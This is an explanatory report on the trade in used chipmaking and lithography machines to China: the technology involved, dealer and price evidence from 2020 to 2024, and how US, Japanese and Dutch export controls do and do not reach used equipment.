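# China's purchases of second-hand chipmaking and lithography equipment

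## How used chipmaking machines are sold, and what export controls cover

Chinese chipmakers have for years bought used chipmaking machines, including lithography machines made by Nikon and Canon in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. They buy mostly through dealers and leasing companies rather than from the manufacturers. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China because the chips it produces can have both military and civilian uses. Most of the used machines are too old for the restrictions to cover, and officials and analysts disagree about how much that matters.

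People in the industry call any machine in a chip factory a tool. A used tool has worked in one factory and goes to another, either as it is or refurbished. To refurbish a tool, its maker or a third party repairs it, tests it and restores it to a stated specification.

### What a lithography machine does

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects the pattern at a quarter or a fifth of its size onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath, add new material and clean the wafer before the next layer begins. The lithography machine may be a stepper, which exposes one small area of the wafer, called a field, at a time, or a scanner, which sweeps a strip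 of light across each field.

How small the features can be depends mainly on this machine, through a simple formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can deliver to the wafer. The factor k1 stands for everything else, such as the coating, the mask design and the angle of illumination. For a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25.

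Moov's *NIKON NSR-2205i12D*, a listing on the Chinese-language site of an American online marketplace, offers a used Nikon stepper with a wavelength of 365 nm (the "i-line" of a mercury lamp) and an aperture of 0.63. Dividing the wavelength by the aperture gives 579 nm, and multiplying that by a factor, k1, of about 0.6 gives a smallest feature near 350 nm, the resolution in the listing. Nikon's *Lineup* page includes a modern immersion scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm, an aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm. The same division gives 143 nm, so k1 must be about 0.27. The shorter wavelength and larger aperture therefore improve the resolution by a factor of four, and the lower k1 improves it by a further factor of a little over two.

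An aperture above 1 is impossible in air. Immersion scanners get there by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The other types on the used market all work dry, and the models that Nikon sells new today show roughly the best that each type can do:

| Type | Wavelength | Aperture | Nikon's stated resolution | Formula with k1 fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 0.62 | 280 nm | 147 nm |
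| KrF | 248 nm | 0.82 | 110 nm | 76 nm |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.92 | 65 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm | 36 nm |

KrF and ArF are the gas mixtures in the lasers. The industry groups these three laser-based types as deep ultraviolet, or DUV. The last column matters for export law. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which use 13.5 nm light, and export controls bar them from going to China at all.

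Coarse machines are still useful for making power chips, communications chips and tiny mechanical sensors, which don't need 38 nm features. Nikon's product catalogue, *Litho Booster* (2025), lists a new i-line stepper for these products. The stepper's best resolution is 350 nm, the same as that of the used machine on Moov, where another example of the used model dates from 1997. Nikon markets the new stepper partly as a replacement for old ones that no longer meet a fab's needs.

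A fab can print finer features than a single exposure allows by splitting one layer's pattern across several rounds of exposure and etching, or by using a printed line as a template for two finer ones. Chipmakers have made 7 nm-class chips this way with immersion scanners ("7 nm" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of a measured feature), but it takes more steps, and successive patterns must line up almost perfectly.

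### From one fab to the next

Infineon, the German chipmaker, sells surplus machines on its website. Its *Wafer Fabrication Equipment* page lists an ASML AT1250, a dry 193 nm scanner from a generation that ASML promoted in 2003 for the 65 nm node. Infineon describes it as in good shape for its age, except that "only one wafer stage is currently working", and invites buyers to inspect it in person or remotely. The scanner has two stages so that it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. A buyer would have to repair or replace the faulty stage, or presumably accept a slower machine.

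Before a tool can leave, the fab has to take it out of production. Technicians disconnect the power, gas and water, clear out chemicals, take the machine apart and crate it. This takes planning. Infineon scheduled one wet-processing tool for dismantling in May 2026 and handover in July. Some machines have been moved before. An ion implanter at Infineon's fab in Kulim, Malaysia, came from Singapore, and Infineon discloses that it has run with boron trifluoride and hydrogen.

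Many fabs would rather not look for the next user themselves, so they sell to a dealer, who takes on the storage and the risk. If a leasing company owns the machine, the fab returns it at the end of the lease and the leasing company finds a buyer. The new owner may ship the machine as it is or refurbish it first, replacing worn parts and testing it against a specification. At the new fab, engineers reassemble the machine, connect it to the equipment that coats and develops the wafers, and adjust it until it prints what the fab needs. This last stage can go badly because a scanner is a precision optical instrument that has just been taken apart and shipped overseas.

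After installing a used machine, the buyer has to worry about spare parts. Infineon offers an implanter built in 2002 with no manuals or spares. It also offers a deposition tool without software, which the buyer must get elsewhere, most obviously from the toolmaker. Infineon's form for the Kulim implanter includes a standard question about whether the tool is complete, partial or a "donor", which is a machine that the buyer strips for parts.

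Sellers differ in how much they know about the machine and the customer. A toolmaker's own refurbishing unit has the drawings, the software and often the service history, and its engineers usually install the machine, so the company learns where it ended up. A chipmaker that sells direct knows how the tool ran but has no particular reason to track it afterwards. Leasing companies know more about contracts than about the machines' optics. Independent dealers range from small brokers to firms that will clear out an entire production line. Online marketplaces connect buyers and sellers and sell related services. Moov, for example, offers refurbishment, transport and insurance for the Nikon stepper, but its listing omits the year of manufacture and the running condition, and gives the wafer size as 50 mm to 300 mm in one place and 200 mm in another.

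Academics have paid little attention to this market. One exception is *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Namdar and Sáenz, 2024), an MIT study sponsored by the US government. Namdar and Sáenz gathered 7,927 listings from nine websites, covering 2010 to March 2024, and interviewed seven senior executives. Only 177 listings were for lithography machines, and one dealer, CSI Semi, had posted 135 of those. Just 36 gave a location, mostly in East Asia and the Pacific. Either few used lithography machines come up for sale or, more likely, most are sold privately, in which case counting public listings is a poor way to estimate the size of the trade.

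Namdar and Sáenz give speed and price as the main reasons to buy used tools, which are often cheaper and arrive sooner than new capacity can come online. Fabs also buy them to keep making old chips. Aircraft and tanks need replacement chips for about 25 years, and one of the executives said that some of those chips have to be made on the same equipment as the originals. A used machine can also give a fab some bargaining power where only one or two firms sell new ones. Chinese fabs may also be unable to buy a new machine at any price, a reason the study does not discuss.

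However, buyers often cannot find out how a used tool has been modified or maintained, brokers do not disclose prices, and the same item may have several product numbers. A tool also has to work with the steps before and after it. For these reasons, according to Namdar and Sáenz, large companies rarely buy used tools for production, and the main customers are research departments, start-ups and universities. This is hard to reconcile with Chinese fabs buying used machines to make chips in volume. The finding rests on very few interviews and does not separate buyers by country, so it is best read as describing large Western and Taiwanese firms (the interviewee's examples were Texas Instruments and TSMC).

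Their figures for the whole market also need care. They cite a 2022 estimate that used sales were at least $10 billion a year and would rise to nearly $50 billion "in the coming years". They also cite a rule of thumb that used sales run at 5 to 10% of new ones. With new sales at around $100 billion, the rule gives $5 billion to $10 billion, which is roughly consistent with the lower estimate. Reaching $50 billion would require the used market to grow far faster than the new one.

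### How export controls attach to a used machine

An exporter of chipmaking equipment has to establish what the machine can do, where it is going and who will use it. Any of these can make a licence necessary.

The technical test comes first, and for lithography it uses the formula above. The US control list, in the online eCFR, sets k1 at 0.25 and the resolution threshold at 45 nm. With 193 nm light, a machine needs an aperture of at least 1.07 to reach that threshold. A dry machine's aperture is always below 1, and even an aperture of 1 would give a resolution of 48 nm. The threshold therefore falls between dry and immersion machines, and the AT1250, which is dry, does not meet the resolution test for control whatever its exact lens.

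To fall under the strictest US entry, a scanner must have fine enough resolution and be able to lay one pattern over another to within 1.50 nm. The next entry sets the limit for this alignment, which repeated patterning depends on heavily, at 2.40 nm. Nearly every other stepper or scanner falls under a third entry, including the 1997 Nikon and any immersion scanner with alignment looser than 2.40 nm. That entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves require a licence for China.

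The Dutch thresholds are the same in substance. Japan's 2023 equipment rules also define controlled machines by the technology they use or by a performance threshold, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Whether an exporter needs a licence, and how hard it is to get, depends on the destination. Japan's rules apply to shipments to any country, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. The Dutch requirement covers exports from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. Officials assess applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor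 manufacturing equipment* (2024).

A machine below every threshold can still need a licence because of who will use it. The US Entity List names organisations that may not receive goods covered by US export rules without a licence, and this can apply even to an old stepper. Japan has "catch-all" controls for goods that are not on its control list but might contribute to weapons. The exporter has to judge that risk, with the help of a published Foreign User List of organisations of concern. In an October answer to exporters, METI (2025), Japan's trade ministry, warned that they may still need a licence when a customer is not on the Foreign User List.

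None of these tests turns on whether the machine is new. The EU is explicit about it. Under general note 3 of the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), listed goods "include both new and used goods". The Netherlands keeps its own supplementary list for some older immersion scanners, and the current version, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), applies the EU's general notes to that list as well. (An updated EU list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a page from a trade-software firm.)

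The US lithography entries have no such sentence, but their tests are purely technical and don't mention prior use, which suggests that they cover used machines. Japan's controls also appear to cover them. According to METI's *安全保障貿易管理ガイダンス［入門編］* (2025), an introductory guide for exporters, list controls depend on function and specification, and an export is any dispatch of goods from Japan to a foreign country, paid or unpaid. METI's examples include returning an imported product to its supplier, so selling a ten-year-old scanner abroad presumably counts too.

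An advanced immersion scanner therefore needs the same licence when it is resold as when it is first sold. When people talk about a used-equipment "gap", they mostly mean older machines below the control thresholds, rather than an exemption for used ones. These are i-line, KrF and dry ArF tools, plus the least accurate immersion scanners. Governments deliberately left them out, at least at first, because they were targeting advanced chips.

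Another weakness is that machines can be resold without the toolmaker's involvement. A dealer has the same legal duties as Nikon or ASML, and in Japan a trader who arranges a sale between two foreign countries may need permission even if the machine never enters Japan. But the dealer must classify the machine correctly, sometimes from a listing that omits even the year of manufacture, and must know the customer. METI acknowledges in the same guide that many small and medium-sized firms do not recognise the need for export control and have made little progress with it internally.

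Dutch and Japanese rules have much less force once a machine is in China, because a sale from one Chinese fab to another is not an export from either country. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) lets the Dutch government attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it later, including for reasons of foreign and security policy, but withdrawal does not bring back a scanner that has already been delivered. US licence requirements for some advanced equipment also cover transfers "to or within" a group of countries that includes China, but to enforce them, American officials would first have to find out that the machine had moved.

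Export controls treat parts much like whole machines. The US and Dutch lists both cover specially designed parts for the immersion scanners in the middle category, and add-ons that raise a controlled scanner's output by as little as about 1%. Parts for an old stepper fall under the same lightly controlled entry as the stepper itself. A fab that cannot find the part it needs can buy a second old machine and take it apart.

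## Chinese buyers and the Japanese used-equipment market, 2020 to early 2024

In September 2020 the US government restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and in December it added SMIC to the Entity List. Whether US export rules covered a used machine depended on where it came from. An American etching machine remained under them regardless of its age or location, while a Nikon stepper built in Japan generally fell outside them. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Buying Used Chip-Making Equipment to Skirt US Restrictions* is therefore only partly right in describing used equipment as outside the restrictions.

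A chip shortage began at about the same time, as people bought more televisions and laptops during the pandemic. Carmakers ran out of chips, and many of the scarce chips were made in older fabs that process 200 mm wafers. New machines for those fabs were hard to get. According to *Thoughts on the Post-COVID-19 Semiconductor Super Cycle* (Greig, 2021), many toolmakers had moved to 300 mm equipment before 2010 and only began rebuilding their 200 mm supply chains after demand recovered in 2016. Delivery times of three to six months had grown to a year or more in some cases. Greig works for SurplusGLOBAL, a dealer in used tools. So even Chinese fabs that lacked SMIC's legal reason to buy old Japanese machines had a commercial one.

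### What the dealers reported about prices

Dealers in Japan told the business newspaper Nikkei that prices of used tools had risen 20% on average within a year, it reported on 28 February 2021 (Jeong, *Used Semiconductor Equipment Prices Soar 20% in One Year Amid US-China Conflict*). Lithography machines had roughly tripled in price. One dealer said that machines that were "basically worthless several years ago" now sold for ¥100 million, about $940,000, according to Asia Times, which cited Nikkei's English edition. A person at Sumitomo Mitsui Finance and Leasing said prices were ten times their level just after the 2008 financial crisis, although chipmakers had cut investment sharply at that time and old machines were cheap. A source at Hitachi Capital, another leasing company, said that a used machine available immediately cost more than a new one.

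Nearly every retelling of the article also repeats the claim that "nearly 90% of used machines appear to be headed to China." It came from a single source at Mitsubishi UFJ Lease & Finance and is that person's impression, not a count. It could refer to the company's own sales, to used machines leaving Japan or to the whole world market, and it could be a share by number or by value. The figure is easy to believe for one leasing company's surplus machines but much less likely for the world market. According to figures from the industry association SEMI in Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments*, Chinese companies bought $18.72 billion of the $71.2 billion of chipmaking equipment sold in 2020, or 26%. Their share of used tools would have had to be more than three times as high.

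The evidence for stockpiling is even weaker. One of Nikkei's sources had "heard that some Chinese makers are just buying up machines" without using them right away, according to ChannelNews' *China Hoards Used Chipmaking Machines To Combat Shortage*, whose headline presents this hearsay as fact. The same article reports that machines 20 to 30 years old were going back into production, and the Sumitomo Mitsui official told Nikkei that the company shipped the machines it took in directly to the next plant. Chinese makers may have been stockpiling some machines and putting others to use.

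Chinese buyers and dealers gave a similar account. *China's chip plants hoard secondhand equipment amid supply crunch* (2021), in the state-run Global Times, quotes an engineer at Ningbo Chipex Semiconductor, which had 30 wafer probe stations (machines that test chips before they are cut from the wafer) and had bought 20 more that year. The company's orders had doubled to more than 10,000 wafers a month. The engineer said most second-hand machines came from Japan and usually cost 30% less than new ones. A dealer in Guangdong province was selling used lithography machines for 3 million to 7 million yuan (about $460,000 to $1.1 million), a range that includes the 100 million yen in Nikkei's report, but this dealer's prices had risen only about 10%.

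Global Times also repeats the press reports on lithography equipment prices, but gives the rise as "more than 300 percent". Nikkei had reported three weeks earlier that prices had tripled, which is a rise of 200%.

Nikkei Asia covered the subject again in an article that KrASIA republished as *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment*. The reprint is undated, but its references to sales for the fiscal year that ended on 31 March and to an earnings call that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC held "last week" place it in April 2022. Industry sources said that used lithography machines had doubled in price over two years. A salesperson at the leasing company Mitsubishi HC Capital knew of items that had gone up fivefold. Shuji Kumazawa of SurplusGLOBAL Japan called the boom unprecedented and said buyers appeared as soon as a machine came on the market.

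Faster delivery explains much of the demand for used equipment. A leasing company told Nikkei Asia that the wait for new equipment had grown from one year to about a year and a half, while a used machine could arrive in about a month. One prominent chipmaker said it would have preferred new machines but could not wait for them. Buyers often bought entire production lines for power chips, and Sumitomo Mitsui Finance and Leasing still saw strong buying at high prices. Many of the 200 mm machines on sale were more than 20 years old, and some sold for their original price.

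The two Nikkei reports are hard to reconcile. If lithography prices had tripled in the year to early 2021, as Tom's Hardware understood the first report, and were only double their early-2020 level in April 2022, they must have fallen by a third in between, during what dealers were calling a boom. More likely, the sources were describing different machines or periods. Neither report gives model numbers or a sample of transactions, and the sources overlap, since Mitsubishi UFJ Lease & Finance and Hitachi Capital merged in April 2021 to form Mitsubishi HC Capital. These firms know the market as well as anyone, but they also have machines to sell. It seems safe to conclude that prices rose steeply, and that lithography prices rose more than those of most other equipment, but neither multiple is reliable enough to use as a price index.

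Toolmakers evidently believed in the demand enough to invest in new machines. Canon decided to release its first new lithography machine for 200 mm wafers in nine years, as Jeong reports, citing Nikkei, and Nikon planned a new i-line machine by fiscal 2024. The new i-line stepper in Nikon's 2025 catalogue is presumably that machine.

### The rush before Japan's controls

In late January 2023 the United States reportedly persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to tighten export controls. For some weeks nobody outside the governments knew which machines Japan would restrict, so Chinese factories had to guess. Johnny Liao, a sales manager at a second-hand equipment business in Shenzhen, told Che for *Tech war*, a report in the *South China Morning Post*, that enquiries had risen significantly within two weeks. Prices of some imported Japanese equipment also rose sharply. A dealer in Ningbo who resold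 Nikon and Canon machines for mature nodes received more enquiries too.

The rules Japan introduced that summer did not cover most such machines, so some of this buying was probably unnecessary. In any case, Che's dealers spoke of enquiries rather than completed sales. The episode does show that the threat of a control can raise prices for equipment that the control never covers, at least while the list of controlled equipment is secret.

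Demand for new, less advanced machines was also strong later that year. Fortune (2023) reported that Tokyo Electron, one of Japan's largest toolmakers, made 43% of its sales in China in the most recent quarter, up from 24% a year earlier. Chinese fabs could still buy new tools of this kind, so a lack of sellers wasn't the only reason they bought used ones.

### The 2024 study for Japan's economy ministry

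The most detailed evidence from these years comes from a study that Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting completed on 27 March 2024 for the Tohoku regional bureau of METI. The bureau was concerned about Japan's own ageing fabs, many of which run machines that toolmakers no longer produce or support. The consultants held 23 interviews, eight with chipmakers, seven with toolmakers and eight with dealers and maintenance firms. They relied on Japanese companies and desk research for conditions in China, and they also spoke to a South Korean chipmaker. Their account of Chinese buyers therefore comes from the buyers' suppliers and competitors.

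The study found that Chinese demand was depleting the stock of used tools and driving up prices. Interviewees described Chinese companies buying complete sets of equipment at prices far above what the trade had considered normal. Machines for 200 mm wafers were the most popular because a fab can convert them to 150 mm or smaller, so one machine suits almost any older line.

This directly affected Japanese fabs, which could still order new equipment for wafers of 200 mm or less but struggled to find it used. Smaller firms with old lines struggled most. Moving to 300 mm wafers was rarely practical. The machines don't fit in cleanrooms designed for smaller ones, so a fab would need a new building, and some products don't suit the larger wafers. Makers of car chips also need their customers' approval to change equipment, which can take a year or more. Meanwhile, the fabs' old machines were getting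 harder to keep running. Chipmakers said they could not get regular maintenance from the toolmaker for 20 to 50% of them, and many bought used tools just for the parts.

Japanese chipmakers also supplied the trade they complained about. Large companies sold their old machines, usually through dealers, when they replaced them. Most of the chipmakers in the METI study accepted that these machines would go abroad, and a few had restrictions to keep them out of China. One chipmaker explained that foreign bids were higher, so any scheme to keep machines in Japan would have to make up the difference. Each fab gains by selling to the highest bidder, but these sales leave other fabs unable to find the old machines they need, such as 20-year-old steppers.

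Toolmakers had largely left refurbishment to others. They told the consultants they had not refurbished tools in recent years because too few came onto the market and those were in poor condition. So they had less chance to see where old machines went.

Some sellers refused a foreign sale if they could not tell where the machine would end up, or asked the buyer for a written undertaking, because they feared that a third party would pass the machine on. The interview summary also records a belief that regulation cannot stop the flow to China, because buyers can go through other companies. People in the trade are well placed to know this, but the study traces no shipment and does not estimate how often it happens. Most of these machines were subject to few restrictions anyway.

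In the opinion of interviewees, some Chinese companies paid so much because they wanted to collect subsidies for machines they had no intention of using, and others because they wanted to copy the parts. The study shows that plenty of public money was available: China's national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase and 200 billion in its second, with 300 billion planned for a third, and provinces and cities added their own support. But it does not identify any buyer who acquired an idle machine to collect a subsidy. A fab that faces an 18-month wait for new equipment has an ordinary reason to overpay for old equipment, and copying parts may be the only way to repair a machine whose maker has stopped supporting it.

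South Korean firms also take part in the trade. Large Korean chipmakers had helped develop independent equipment firms since the 1990s, and engineers from those firms later started others. The biggest could afford to buy up machines and hold large stocks of parts. They sold used goods mainly to customers in Japan and China, so a Japanese fab might buy from Korea the kind of part that had left Japan inside a used machine.

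The consultants asked the industry about seven policy ideas, none of which would have restricted exports. The closest to a restriction was tax relief for companies that sold used tools and parts within Japan first. On a scale of one to three, respondents gave it 2.6 for necessity but only 2.0 for feasibility. A maintenance firm worried that traders would buy up machines just to get the tax break, while a toolmaker thought the market was already global and needed little government intervention. Subsidies to help Japanese fabs buy equipment scored higher, at 2.7 for necessity and 2.3 for feasibility.

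### What the machines make

Greig counted about 200 fabs worldwide that process 200 mm wafers, with roughly a quarter of all wafer capacity, and listed their products as analog, power-management and radio chips, sensors and individual power transistors. These go into phones, cars, monitors and industrial equipment. Nikkei's first report emphasised the chips that drive displays and manage power in household devices. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to power chips for electric vehicles.

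The METI study lists individual Chinese fabs of this kind. The carmaker BYD makes power chips on 150 mm wafers in Ningbo and on 200 mm wafers in Changsha. China Resources Microelectronics has a 150 mm fab in Wuxi for analog and power chips with features of 0.35 to 0.5 microns. SMIC's older Tianjin fab processes 80,000 wafers a month, each 200 mm in diameter, for logic, power and mixed-signal chips with features of 0.15 to 0.35 microns. A plant in Guangzhou makes sensors on 150 mm wafers. An old i-line stepper can easily print features at the upper end of these ranges. The used Nikon on Moov's marketplace has a stated resolution of 350 nm, or 0.35 microns.

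The list does not record what equipment each fab runs, so it shows where used tools would be useful, not where they went. The Chinese fabs on it are generally newer than the Japanese ones, with a few exceptions such as GTA Semiconductor in Shanghai, which still had a line from 1992. The consultants thought Chinese demand for used tools might grow as fabs expanded. Japanese fabs, by contrast, mainly wanted used tools to keep existing lines going.

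Some "mature" chips are new products. Companies are developing silicon carbide power chips, used in electric cars, on small wafers, and need machines that can handle wafers of that size. An i-line machine can also print the coarse layers of a more advanced chip, so its age alone does not show what a fab uses it for. But the dealers and interviewees of these years talked about mature chips, and nothing in their accounts suggests a large trade in used immersion scanners.

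### How much equipment changed hands

Every estimate of the used market covers the whole world, and most come from companies that trade in it:

| Source | World used market per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greig | $3.2 billion to $6.3 billion | 5 to 10% of 2020 capital spending of $63 billion |
| Namdar and Sáenz | $5 billion to $10 billion | 5 to 10% of new sales of about $100 billion |
| Moov, older range | $5.9 billion to $11.8 billion | Earlier industry estimates |
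| Moov, revised in 2022 | $12.4 billion to $28.2 billion | Moov's own recalculation |

The METI study gives both Moov ranges but does not explain the recalculation. The first three rows are less independent than they look, because the older Moov range is exactly 5 to 10% of $118 billion, so it almost certainly applies the same rule of thumb to a later year's sales. Moov's revision would put the used market at between 11 and 24% of that total. Moov has an interest in a large market, but it also sees more transactions than an academic can.

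The other available figures measure different things. Moov's chief executive told Lin in 2023 that active listings on the marketplace had passed $4 billion (*US second-hand semiconductor equipment platform Moov vying for lucrative market*). That is the value of machines still for sale, some of which may take years to sell. SurplusGLOBAL was spending $65 million to $100 million a year on used equipment, according to Greig, or 1% to 3% of the market by Greig's estimate. If a well-known international dealer accounts for so little of the trade, a few interviews with dealers cannot establish the trade's total size.

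Lithography is a small part of the used-equipment market. Namdar and Sáenz estimate the market for i-line steppers at about $0.69 billion, compared with $5.8 billion for immersion scanners. They rate the potential for used lithography machines as relatively low, even for standard models. In a thinly traded market like this, a few determined buyers could plausibly double or triple prices without buying many machines, so the reported prices are weak evidence of how many machines were sold.

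Customs codes for chipmaking equipment are too coarse to separate used machines from new ones. Japan's import tariff schedule, in kanzei.or.jp's *HS Code 8486.20*, puts machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits under one heading, by number and weight, whether used or new. The six-digit heading is international, so it also covers Japan's exports. China divides the heading more finely. Its ten-digit code for i-line lithography machines other than steppers, listed on a page titled *制造半导体器件或集成电路用的 I 线光刻机*, specifies the type of machine and the light source, but not whether the machine is used.

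Chinese customs publish the number and value of imported lithography machines by country. In January and February 2024, China imported 32 from the Netherlands for $1.057 billion, according to TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024). The average of about $33 million each suggests that most were modern scanners. Thirty used machines at 100 million yen each would add less to the total than one more machine at that average price. New i-line steppers are also cheap, so a low average price for Japanese machines would be only weak evidence that they were used. Chinese import statistics are also generally based on where a machine was made, so a used ASML scanner bought from a Japanese dealer would count as Dutch.

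There is no official count of the used chipmaking machines that China buys, from Japan or elsewhere. Even the totals for all equipment vary widely. For China in 2020, Global Times gives $13.7 billion, SEMI's later figure is $18.72 billion, and Bloomberg, as quoted by Asia Times, gives almost $32 billion. Differences in coverage probably explain most of the gap, and none of the three has a separate figure for used tools.

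## US, Japanese and Dutch rules, and what they left open, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the United States began restricting chipmaking equipment for China as a whole, after previously concentrating on companies it had put on a restricted list, such as SMIC. The new rule controlled equipment essential to making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of such chips in China, according to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a later rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. An American engineer may therefore need permission to service a machine in an advanced Chinese fab even if US law does not otherwise cover the machine.

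For logic chips, "advanced" means the 16/14 nm generation or finer, and for flash memory it means 128 layers or more. These definitions appear in an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China.

Lithography was the obvious gap in the 2022 US rule, because the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* recounts ASML's position that it could keep shipping everything except EUV machines from the Netherlands. The three governments reached an outline deal in January 2023. Japan's list of controlled equipment took effect that July, and a Dutch licence requirement followed in September. The Dutch rule covered ASML's best immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

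The United States and the Netherlands then treated older immersion scanners differently. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to machines that align patterns to within 2.40 nm (the strictest tier stops at 1.50 nm). The Netherlands put the older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under its own licence requirement in September 2024. Three months later the United States moved this class of scanner out of the control entry that requires a licence for all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the machines also have legitimate uses in making less advanced chips and did not warrant a nationwide requirement.

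The lithography rules changed less in 2025. The Dutch list of November 2025 still covered some older immersion scanners, and Japan kept its equipment list and catch-all controls.

### Three used machines

Suppose a Chinese fab makes only mature chips, is on no government's list of restricted companies, and wants to buy a used machine from a seller in one of the three countries. The last row shows a newer scanner for comparison.

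| Used machine | Licence to leave the US? | Licence to leave the Netherlands? | Licence to leave Japan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line stepper | No | No | No |
| Dry ArF scanner | No | No | No |
| ASML NXT:1980i | Not for all of China, only for some buyers | Yes, since September 2024 | Probably not |
| ASML NXT:2000i or newer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry for the NXT:1980i in Japan is an inference. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Japan's country-wide controls resemble the American ones for equipment used only in advanced production, and the NXT:1980i is not in that group. Japan also has some controls based on the end user.

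Accounts of the restrictions on selling the NXT:1980i to China differ, largely because they describe different countries' rules. The committee writes that only specific Chinese companies are barred from buying the machine, which fits the American rule. The Dutch rule requires exporters to get a licence to sell it to any Chinese buyer, though officials may grant one. According to the committee, Chinese orders for the model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, although most of 2024 had passed before the Dutch requirement began.

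A used NXT:1980i may already be outside the Netherlands. If ASML delivered one to a South Korean fab in 2018, for example, the machine left before the Dutch requirement existed. A sale from that fab to China would fall under South Korean law and, in some cases, US law. Chinese buyers can therefore get this model more easily used than from ASML, at least legally.

The 45 nm resolution test for control does not cover the dry ArF scanner, and SemiAnalysis argued in early 2023 that governments had set the threshold in the wrong place. Its argument depends on a technique that turns each printed line into four. The metal lines in TSMC's 7 nm generation repeat every 40 nm, so the scanner only has to print lines about 80 nm wide that repeat every 160 nm. A dry ArF scanner with an aperture of 0.93 has a wavelength-to-aperture ratio of 208 nm. Dividing 80 by 208 gives a k1 of 0.385, well above the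 physical limit of 0.25. For a 16 nm-class chip, whose lines repeat every 64 nm, the same calculation gives a k1 of between 0.41 and 0.48 for the better KrF machines, also above the limit.

Optically, a dry scanner could therefore make 7 nm chips, but the formula leaves out alignment, which SemiAnalysis says regulators should also consider. SemiAnalysis also concedes that a dry scanner would be less economical than an immersion one for these chips. TSMC and SMIC both used immersion scanners when they made 7 nm chips without EUV, so the dry route is a theoretical possibility that a state-subsidised fab might one day find worth paying for. Chinese fabs also don't need the used market for dry scanners. China bought 64% of the dry lithography machines that ASML sold in its 2024 financial year, by number, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

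### When US law reaches a foreign dealer

A used machine built in Japan or the Netherlands can still fall under US law. The December 2024 rule covers a foreign-made tool if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that relies on major equipment derived from such technology. It also covers a tool that contains a chip from such a plant. American equipment is so common in chip factories that the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes every chip meets this test. A seller has to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Read literally, the presumption includes chips in the control electronics of a 1990s stepper.

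Only some sales that fall under US law require a licence. Sellers need one to send the best immersion scanners anywhere in China, unless an exemption applies. For most other tools, including old steppers, the requirement depends on whether the deal involves a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The United States gives this mark to companies that it believes support, or could support, China's production of advanced chips.

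There are also exemptions for allies. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, 33 countries are exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. South Korea does belong to a wider group of partner countries (group A:5 in the regulations), which spares its dealers part of the burden. For a sale to a Footnote 5 company, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Dealer and place of sale | Old i-line or dry ArF machine | NXT:1980i |
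|---|---|---|
| Japanese dealer, from Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| Chinese-owned dealer, from Japan | No US licence | Licence |
| Korean dealer, from South Korea | No US licence | Licence, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
| Malaysian dealer, from Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese dealer, within China | Licence | Licence |

The table assumes that the machine was built outside the United States and contains at least one chip. The first row covers much of the trade in old Nikon and Canon machines, which US law does not restrict. Only Japanese law applies, and it does not list such machines. Under the last row, a dealer in Shanghai legally needs US permission to sell a 25-year-old Japanese stepper to a Footnote 5 fab in the same city, though probably few such dealers apply. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the fab that was always going to use it does not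 count as a transfer.

Several of the warning signs that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in the same rule apply directly to the trade in used equipment. One is an order from a distributor that has no factory, for equipment that the supplier would normally install at the customer's site. Another is uncertainty about whether an earlier sale of the item had the licence it needed. A third is an order from a fab for equipment too advanced for the chips it claims to make. A warning sign does not prohibit a sale, but a seller under US law who ignores one will struggle to claim ignorance later.

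Some used machines arrive without software, so controls on software also matter. Under the December 2024 rule, a licence key for a machine or its software is subject to the same controls as the product it unlocks. If the US adds the buyer to the Entity List after the machine arrives, a new key can require a US export licence even though the first one did not.

The rule also created a supervised channel for old equipment. A listed fab that does not make advanced chips can receive less sensitive tools without an individual licence if its entry on the list allows it. The supplier has to notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. Only one company qualified at the start. The channel excludes the controlled immersion scanners but not the kinds of stepper that dominate the used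 trade.

### Subsidiaries and concealed buyers

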